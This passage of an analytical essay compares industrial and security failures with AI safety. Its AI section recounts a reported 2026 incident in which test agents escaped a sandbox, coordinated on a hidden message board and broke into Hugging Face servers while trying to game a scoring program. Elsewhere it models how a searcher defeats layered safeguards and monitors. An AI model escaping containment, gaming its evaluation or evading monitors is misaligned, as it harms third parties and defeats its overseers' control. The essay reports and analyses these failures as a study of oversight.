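The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. There were 394 deaths on board in 2025, against a five-year average of 198. Most were in the crash of Air India flight 171, which both main manufacturers leave out of their statistics because investigators haven't yet established the cause. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025. Including the Air India crash would raise it to 0.11.

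Better aircraft explain part of the fall in accidents. According to Airbus, crews flew working aircraft into the ground at an 87% lower rate in the generation of jets that introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss-of-control accidents were 91% less frequent in the next generation, whose software stops pilots from exceeding safe limits. These comparisons may overstate the aircraft's effect, because newer jets also fly in a later period and may belong to better-run airlines.

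Organisation also seems to matter. Barnett credits training, regulators and accident investigators as well as technology, but his study measured the trend and did not try to separate its causes. In the group of countries with the worst records, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, though careful airlines may also be more likely to join.

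Aviation can also learn from a steady supply of small failures. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 2025, 33 of which killed nobody. Ten were tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway. In the United States, accident investigators work independently of the regulator and the industry and publish their findings in full, and a separate system collects anonymous reports of mistakes without assigning blame. There are gaps elsewhere, and IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

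The 737 MAX shows that drift can happen even in aviation. But regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year after the crashes, and the long-term improvement in safety continued. Strong outside scrutiny can therefore overcome the tendency to drift. This does not show that AI failures will be frequent and mild enough to allow the same learning.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting the way NASA did. They name four mechanisms and say all four now operate at once.

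Competition between companies and between the United States and China creates production pressure, which makes safety work look like delay. False assurance from past success arises when a company treats good test results and trouble-free releases as proof that the next, more capable model is safe. Structural secrecy means that dividing work among teams can keep a safety finding from the people who decide on a release, even if nobody hides it. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

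The word "erosion" describes Boeing's case better than AI's. The FAA had the power to check Boeing's work and gave much of that power away, whereas AI companies have never faced a regulator that strong. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic".

They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They point to safety researchers who resigned, companies that revised their safety policies, and models that behaved worse in use than in tests. All of this fits normalisation, but it also fits organisations that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. A full record exists only after a disaster. Engineers could measure the damage to a shuttle seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though awareness may not be enough.

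Their three historical cases, all disasters with unusually thorough investigations, can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in all five industries it covered. But the review collected studies of normalised deviance, so it was likely to find them.

To tell drift from learning, Barkett and colleagues suggest going through successive versions of each company's safety policy and recording what happened before each change. Loosening the rules after a rival's release points to drift, while changing them after new safety findings points to learning. The proposal is good, but they haven't carried it out.

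### Removing the hazard

Drift weakens safeguards that people have to maintain, so one answer is to design systems that need fewer of them. Kroll and colleagues argue that designers should, where possible, remove the hazardous state instead of adding controls to manage it. This also addresses Perrow's concern about complexity, because removing a hazard can reduce both risk and complexity.

The pump company could fit pumps that can't produce more pressure than its pipes can hold. It would then need no cut-out to prevent bursts from excess pump pressure, and no test that managers could postpone. However an evolved program exploited the pump count, it couldn't burst a pipe that way. The protection would still depend on nobody later installing a stronger pump, and it would cover only hazards that someone has identified.

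Kroll and colleagues object to asking about risk "from AI" itself, because harm depends on how a system is built, used and managed. This is largely true of the pump plant, since the same program is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on an unprotected line. Their approach helps less if a capable agent can look for routes to harm that its designers never considered.

People sometimes change a test instead of fixing the fault it reveals. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and its risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss. The sale set off a run, and the bank collapsed.

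Some software companies, however, bind themselves with an "error budget", a limit on how much an online service may fail. A target of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of failure a month. If a team uses up its budget, the accepted response is to delay new features. Managers can override the limit, but must then explain their decision in a formal review. Kroll and colleagues say this works because leaders commit in advance. It probably also helps that customers immediately notice an outage, but not a weakened safety test.

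### What AI companies have done

Company documents are weak evidence of how staff treat warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. These scores measure written commitments rather than behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, scored 50% partly because it promised regular security training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. Such checks would provide much better evidence.

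One recent decision suggests that companies don't always give in to production pressure. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A company that had fully normalised such results would have released the model. But we can't tell from one decision whether the standards themselves are weakening, and outsiders don't see the cases where a company decided to accept a poor result.

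Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause looks more like drift, since the company removed a limit it had set for itself. But it could also reflect a considered judgement that pausing alone would achieve little. Applying Barkett's test would require knowing what prompted the change, which can't be determined from the loosening of the rule alone.

In October, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, Anthropic's margin of safety will shrink as its models become more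 capable, even if the company doesn't relax its rules.

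## What company security failures show

A hacker who gets past one safeguard looks for a way past the next, and any search that keeps whatever scores well does the same in effect. Hacked companies therefore provide evidence about safeguards that industrial accidents can't, because a failed part such as a stuck gauge doesn't look for a way past them.

### Chance failures and searches

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each fails against one random event in 100, independently of the others. All three then fail against one event in a million:

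1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now replace the random events with something that searches. Each of its tries has a 1 in 100 chance of beating the safeguard in front of it, and it learns when it has got past. It keeps what worked and starts on the next safeguard. The average number of tries it needs is:

100 + 100 + 100 = 300

A fourth safeguard of the same quality would make the random failure 100 times rarer, but would cost the searcher only 100 more tries.

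Feedback makes most of the difference. A searcher that found out only whether it had beaten all three at once would need about a million tries. The figure of 300 also assumes that nobody reacts to the failed tries. If each failed try has a chance d of getting the searcher caught and shut out for good, its chance of passing all three safeguards is:

(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99d))³

| Chance that a failed try gets the searcher caught | Chance that it passes all three |
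|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 75% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.08% |

A monitor that catches one in ten failed attempts protects far better against a patient searcher than a fourth safeguard does. Attackers can also deliberately look for a common-cause failure, such as one password that opens several systems.

An evolutionary search resembles this searcher if its candidates encounter the safeguards during the search, getting past each one raises the score, and there is no penalty for failed candidates. Suppose the pump company's simulator includes three pressure limits, and evading each one increases a program's output. In a population of 1,000, about ten programs will evade the first limit by chance. Selection copies them, and their descendants then face the second limit.

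The resemblance disappears if output rises only when a program evades all three limits. Partial progress then doesn't improve a candidate's score, and a run of 50,000 candidates has only about a 5% chance of success. If the simulator leaves out the limits, the search can't select for programs that evade them. A program with fixed rules also stops learning once the company installs it, so the ordinary figures for random failure describe it better. An agent, however, can keep learning during a task, for example from an error message.

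### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, a credit-reporting company, holds financial records on most adults in the United States. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used web software package. Equifax forwarded the warning to more than 400 people and told them to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their records. Attackers got in through that site in May, and the company took 76 days to notice.

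A second safeguard should have exposed them much sooner. Equifax had a tool that inspected network traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted data. The certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. Fortune (2018), drawing on a report by the Government Accountability Office, puts the lapse at 10 months. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts it at 19 months. When staff finally renewed the certificate in late July, they saw the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

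The attackers made about 9,000 database queries and found unencrypted login details that gave them access to more databases. The more attempts an attack takes, the more likely a working monitor is to detect it. If a working tool had flagged just one query in a thousand at random, the chance of it missing all 9,000 would have been about 1 in 8,000.

The breach exposed the data of 148 million people, or 56% of American adults. The committee's Republican staff, who investigated for 14 months, called it "entirely preventable". They were judging in hindsight, but the company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, which is hard to attribute to a single mistake.

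### Microsoft, 2023

A company's servers use a secret signing key to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone who steals the key can forge passes, so companies replace their keys regularly. Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand until 2021, when the procedure led to a major cloud outage and the company stopped replacing them. It had no alert to tell staff the age of the active keys. A key from 2016, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked in 2023.

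The decision was understandable in terms of reliability, because replacing keys had caused a failure that customers could see, while leaving an old key in place caused none. An old key becomes dangerous only if somebody steals it, which happened in this case.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what followed. The board was a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. In May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which several investigators link to the Chinese state, used the key to read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from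 the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-ins on 15 June, about a month after the first known one, using an alert its own staff had written. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Nine months later, after pursuing 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

There had been warnings for years. Investigators connect the group to attacks on Google in 2009 and on the security firm RSA in 2011, both of which targeted systems that verify users' identities. In 2021 the group got into Microsoft's network and looked for documents about such systems. The group was, in effect, a searcher that kept what it learned for more than a decade. Meanwhile, Microsoft's pause in replacing keys had become permanent without much notice, much like the normalisation of deviance.

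The board wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings might be understandable. Taken together, it concluded, they showed an inadequate security culture.

### Who pays for security and who bears the loss

Both companies could afford to prevent these attacks. One explanation for why they didn't is that a company pays the whole cost of its security but suffers only part of the loss when that security fails. Most of the people in Equifax's files had never chosen to deal with Equifax and couldn't take their records elsewhere.

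In an invented example, a company can spend $3 million a year to cut its annual chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. A breach would do $200 million of damage, of which the company would bear $40 million.

Saving to everyone: 4% × $200 million = $8 million a year

Saving to the company: 4% × $40 million = $1.6 million a year

The spending is well worth it for society, but it leaves the company $1.4 million a year worse off. It would pay for itself only if the company bore at least 37.5% of the damage.

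Fines and lawsuits raise the company's share of the costs. In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement with US authorities worth up to $700 million, which is less than $5 for each person affected. Microsoft shifted costs onto its customers by charging extra for the log they needed to detect a failure at Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that cloud companies should stop charging for such logs.

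But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because some of Microsoft's competitors had similar incentives and did better. After the 2009 attacks, Google rebuilt its login systems, automated the replacement of keys where it could, and began recording the passes it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. Amazon gives each customer's users separate keys. Every technical practice the board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers. The board learned this largely from the providers themselves, which is weaker evidence than an audit.

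Companies also change. In 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose security over new features, but the board thought the company had since drifted from that principle. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credits Microsoft with significant effort to fix old weaknesses. Equifax budgeted an extra $200 million for security and technology in the year after its breach, according to Fortune, though it gave no earlier figures for comparison. Google had been a victim in 2009 too, and all three companies invested heavily after an attack had succeeded.

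### The test that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of AI agents left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on language models and were not products of a genetic algorithm. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, and the two companies contained the incident.

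The fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

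The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each one, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method, but OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, which was a proxy for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

Many of the tasks had no honest solution. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness cannot be used to break into 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent earned nothing for reporting that a task was impossible.

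Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to an internal package service. All the agents shared that service, and it could reach the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited systems for nuclear plants and worked as a contractor for OpenAI, said this meant the environment wasn't truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often disconnect such systems physically. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, TIME reporter Booth (2026) quotes her as saying that what counts as safe in a nuclear plant is "so different from what big tech considers safe".

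OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI also has software that monitors an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests.

### Signs from May onwards

The dates below come from the two August accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package service |
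| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic knocks out the service, and security staff open an incident |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the service, which erases the messages, and restarts tests |
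| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity |

The outage was OpenAI's best chance to stop this. Security staff fixed the access problem they had found, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. This looks like the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. Replacing the service also removed the visible symptom without changing the agents, which had a new board within about a day of the restart.

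OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the alert on 19 July. The independent researchers didn't check this part of the account because the events of May and OpenAI's handling of them were outside their remit.

### How the agents got so far

The message board turned many separate attempts into one search with feedback. An agent that found a way past a barrier would normally have lost it when its run ended, but on the board it could post the discovery for others to build on. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing time left, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Failed attempts had few consequences for them because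 nobody was watching. This process resembles that of the searcher that needs 300 tries, except that these agents could also reason about what to try next.

The agents didn't need to attack anybody to get full marks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

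Early press reports of a hunt for the answers were partly right. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

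OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Over one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and test code, and reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. An evolutionary search spreads an exploit in a similar way. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

### The harm and the response

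Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts. The company counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Agents also broke into four accounts on four public services, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster but did not affect customer data or products.

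Nobody at OpenAI used an off switch during the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The independent researchers don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. As with Microsoft, an outsider had noticed the problem before the company did. OpenAI got in touch when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but was still unaware of its own part. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

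OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, although the law probably didn't require it to. Booth reports that the relevant laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With thresholds that high, the laws do little about the economic problem, which is that the company running a test may not be the one harmed. In this case, OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face suffered the break-in.

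OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, which addresses the objective itself.

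OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result may make the monitoring look better than it is. In another experiment, a model given ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The missing safeguards clearly mattered, and the same model is less dangerous in ordinary use than a failure under test conditions suggests.

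The independent account has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the account covered and could remove confidential material, although the researchers say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

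### Lost control, or doing what it was scored on

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, didn't think the agents had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. On this reading, the agents hacked because OpenAI had set them a hacking test, loosened the safeguards and left a path to the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the agents needn't have had malicious goals of their own. But he thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, and said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

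Both men spoke in July, before the detailed accounts came out. Those accounts support Woodward on the motive. The agents kept returning to the score in their reasoning, and when they discussed falsifying their own records, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But "asked to do something" is too generous, because the instructions excluded what they did and the attack gained them nothing. Some agents gave up their chance of a good score to run experiments for the others, though many of them believed they had already spoiled that chance.

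OpenAI also lost control in the ordinary sense that its staff didn't know what the agents were doing and didn't stop them in time. A badly scored test, a shared service and a weekend without monitoring were enough to cause this, even if no agent wanted to escape.

Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while".

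## What the analogies establish and what they do not

Of the disasters and break-ins described so far, only the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved AI agents. The rest are relevant to AI by analogy. People who cite Chernobyl or *Challenger* in arguments about AI seldom say exactly what they think those cases prove, and the cases support some conclusions much better than others.

### How an argument from analogy works

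An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that they are probably alike in some further way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed it would also relieve pain, and later tests proved him right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this example and compares the main theories of what makes such arguments good.

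The philosopher Mary Hesse set these arguments out as tables. In her format, the argument from industry to AI looks roughly like this.

| Industrial companies | AI developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Face pressure to produce | Face pressure to release models | Known similarity |
| Lose time and output to safeguards | Lose time and computing power to safeguards | Known similarity |
| Often answer to inspectors who can close a site | Mostly test and approve their own models | Known difference |
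| Sometimes ran known hazards with weak safeguards | Will probably do the same | Inferred similarity |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and those down a column vertical. In her 1966 theory, a good analogy needs observable similarities, and its vertical relations have to be causal. In this table, that means the pressure to produce has to be part of the reason companies neglected their safeguards. An analogy fails if something essential in the first column is known to be missing from the second.

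Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is, because some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but the ancient planet was more likely to support life because cold hinders life. Likewise, NASA had safety engineers and AI companies have safety teams, but this similarity doesn't support the argument that AI companies will repeat NASA's mistakes, because safety staff make neglect less likely.

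Paul Bartha's later theory starts with the vertical relations. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument projects onto the new case. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. For example, the lack of outside inspectors matters a great deal to whether AI companies will neglect safeguards, but hardly at all to whether a badly wired stop button will work.

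These tests don't produce a probability. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticises Bartha for relying on a list of qualitative criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between two meanings of "plausible". An idea can be plausible in the sense that it has some degree of probability, or only in the sense that it has enough support to deserve investigation. A good analogy can show that an idea is plausible in the second sense without establishing whether its probability is 2% or 60%.

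### Four conclusions

The accidents might support any of four conclusions:

- (a) competent organisations sometimes run known hazards with weak safeguards;
- (b) an off switch can fail when people need it;
- (c) AI developers will probably run known hazards with weak safeguards too;
- (d) the result would be a catastrophe.

The cases are direct examples of conclusion (a), so it needs no analogy. One well-documented case is enough to show that something sometimes happens, and there are several. Staff at Buncefield knowingly filled tanks that had no working high-level switch, and NASA kept flying with seals it knew were being damaged. Showing that this happens often would require a count of organisations that faced similar hazards, including those where nothing went wrong.

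The cases also establish (b) directly. They carry over to AI quite well, because a switch that stops an AI system also depends on equipment, software and people. The emergency button at Buncefield failed because nobody had connected it, which had nothing to do with what the tank held. To estimate how often a particular switch would fail, its owner needs to test it under realistic conditions, including rare states like those in which Chernobyl's shutdown rods added power.

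(c) depends on an analogy. The evidence for the causal connection is reasonably good, since production pressure and a run of quiet years did help to weaken safeguards at several sites. The evidence for the word "probably" in (c) is weaker. Aviation is under similar pressure and has become much safer, so pressure doesn't reliably make safety worse, and AI companies differ from airlines in ways that could matter in either direction.

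Since July, part of (c) no longer depends on analogy. OpenAI tested agents at hacking with its monitoring switched off and a route to the internet left open, after its staff had seen warning signs. So at least one leading AI developer has done what the industrial companies did. Finding out whether such lapses are typical would require an audit of several companies' tests over a fixed period, including tests in which nothing went wrong.

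The accidents give (d) very little support. At both Buncefield and Bhopal, people let several safeguards lapse, but Buncefield killed nobody and Bhopal killed thousands. Much of the difference came from what was in the tanks and who lived nearby. How much harm carelessness causes depends largely on the hazard it releases. Industrial accidents can't show how much damage an AI system could do, so someone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe has to show that separately.

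### Why famous accidents can't give a failure rate

Writers choose famous accidents because they happened, and their accounts, like the stories about evolved programs, don't count the cases where nothing went wrong. If an industry meets a million dangerous situations and its safeguards fail only once in 10,000, there will still be 100 accidents. A chapter could therefore describe four disasters even if the safeguards almost always worked.

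The sample is also limited to disasters that were thoroughly investigated. The three that Barkett and colleagues studied have unusually full records. Organisations that avoid disaster don't release such records, so the sample leaves out every organisation that weakened its safeguards and then corrected itself.

Records of AI incidents have a similar problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. It would include a dramatic chatbot failure but probably not a test that somebody quietly stopped in time.

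A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the cases before knowing how they turned out. For fuel depots, that could mean listing every tank that operated with a broken switch in a given year and then counting the overflows. For AI, it could mean listing every agent test that a company ran without monitoring in a given month. The companies hold those records, so outsiders can't do this without their help.

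### What 2,300 quiet experiments would show

A clean record is also evidence, and for a narrow question it can give a number. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve ran more than 2,300 experiments. Suppose that none of them caused any harm outside the computers they ran on. If the experiments are independent and each has the same chance p of causing such harm, the 3/n rule for switches that have never failed applies here too. The exact bound is the p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

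(1 − p)^2300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The true risk may be far lower, or zero, but the bound alone can't rule out 1,300 harmful experiments per million. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about three million experiments without harm.

Assuming independence is generous because only 11 people ran the experiments. If harm depended mainly on whether the user was careless, and a careless user would almost certainly cause some, the record would amount to 11 trials instead of 2,300. The upper bound on the share of careless users would then be 24%.

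The bound also applies only to similar experiments with similarly capable systems. These experiments were searches for mathematical objects, run by experts, so they can't bound the risk from hundreds of agents trying to break into software. Their safety record counts for less with each more capable model. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for new safety evidence with every generation.

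Narayanan and Kapoor say that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events, such as the car accidents that insurers use, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to precise figures for (d), and it applies equally to confidence that the figure is close to zero.

### Where AI differs from a chemical works

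The table compares the industrial accidents with two products of an evolutionary search, a pump controller with fixed rules and a capable agent.

| | Industrial accidents | Pump controller | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | Mostly near the site | In and around the plant | Anywhere its network access reaches |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Seconds, once a fault starts | Many actions a minute, without rest |
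| Recovery | The dead are lost, but society recovers | The same | Good after small incidents, perhaps impossible after a takeover |
| Finding the cause | Usually possible, sometimes disputed | Engineers can read and rerun the program | Written reasoning helps but may mislead |
| Active search for a way past safeguards | None | Only while the search runs | Possible at any time |
| Learning from small accidents | Possible, though companies often ignored them | Cheap in a simulator | Possible while failures stay small |

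The industrial evidence applies almost directly to the controller, which is similar enough to ordinary machinery. It applies less directly to the agent, which differs from such machinery mostly in ways that make it more dangerous. If the agent looks for ways past its safeguards, the failure rates measured for stuck valves and worn switches are of little use in estimating its risk. The harm it causes is also less confined to one place, as when a test run by another company affected Hugging Face.

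In other ways AI looks safer. Engineers can copy a program, run it through a million simulated months, break its sensors one at a time and then restore the original. Nobody could test the safeguards at Bhopal by letting the tank overheat a thousand times. Engineers can also replay an AI accident with one thing changed, which gives them evidence that investigators of a chemical explosion almost never get. OpenAI did this when it reran the hacking test with its normal controls in place.

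But if thousands of customers run copies of the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. And rerunning a test is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside it. If a simulator leaves out bearing wear, a million runs will not show the effects of wear, and an agent that recognises a test can behave well in every repetition.

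### The case that the first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use engineering disasters to argue that people won't learn to control superintelligent AI in time. Their main example in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the book's website, is OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*.

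OceanGate's submersible had a carbon-fibre hull, fitted with acoustic sensors and strain gauges meant to warn of a failure. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told managers that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring wasn't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

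Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are useless to people who lack a theory of what they mean. They think AI developers are in this position, since nobody can say which of a model's odd behaviours predict what a much more capable one will do. Other engineers learned by trial and error. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from those failures to build safer ones. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system kills everyone, AI developers can't learn this way.

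*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the same argument with an easier technology, on the grounds that a bad steam engine kills at most its driver. This understates the danger, since steamboat boiler explosions could kill hundreds, but the argument still holds because other engineers were always left to build a better boiler.

An error is final when it removes the means of correcting it, and even a small error can do this. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives as its first example Viking 1, a NASA probe that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Controllers then sent it new software for its ageing battery that accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. The mistake would have taken minutes to fix on a workbench, but the controllers could no longer contact the probe.

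An AI system that copied itself beyond its makers' reach would be a similar case. But the analogy doesn't show that such a system is likely, or that it would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book contains less evidence for its title than a reader would expect. They have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, but their complaint is fair about the engineering stories. Those stories help support (c), but to support (d), Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that no current method can make a superintelligence safe.

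OceanGate also fits the conclusion less neatly than suggested. Lochridge and outside experts understood the danger and warned of it five years before the implosion. The company's main failing was ignoring them, a problem that better management or a regulator could have solved.

The central disagreement is whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs weak enough to study safely will unavoidably differ in many critical ways from the first truly dangerous ones. A commenter quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agrees that the two situations differ but does not accept that the differences must matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t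 solved*, he says that alignment has turned out easier than expected because researchers can fail many times and improve their safeguards along with the models.

In Bartha's terms, they are arguing about whether there is a critical difference, and general statements on either side can't settle that. One candidate is that a system able to defeat its overseers has an option no weaker system had, so its good behaviour until then may not show how it will behave once it has that option. Leike's record of survivable failures comes entirely from systems without that option. It is good evidence about the next, slightly better model, but gets weaker as the gap in capability grows.

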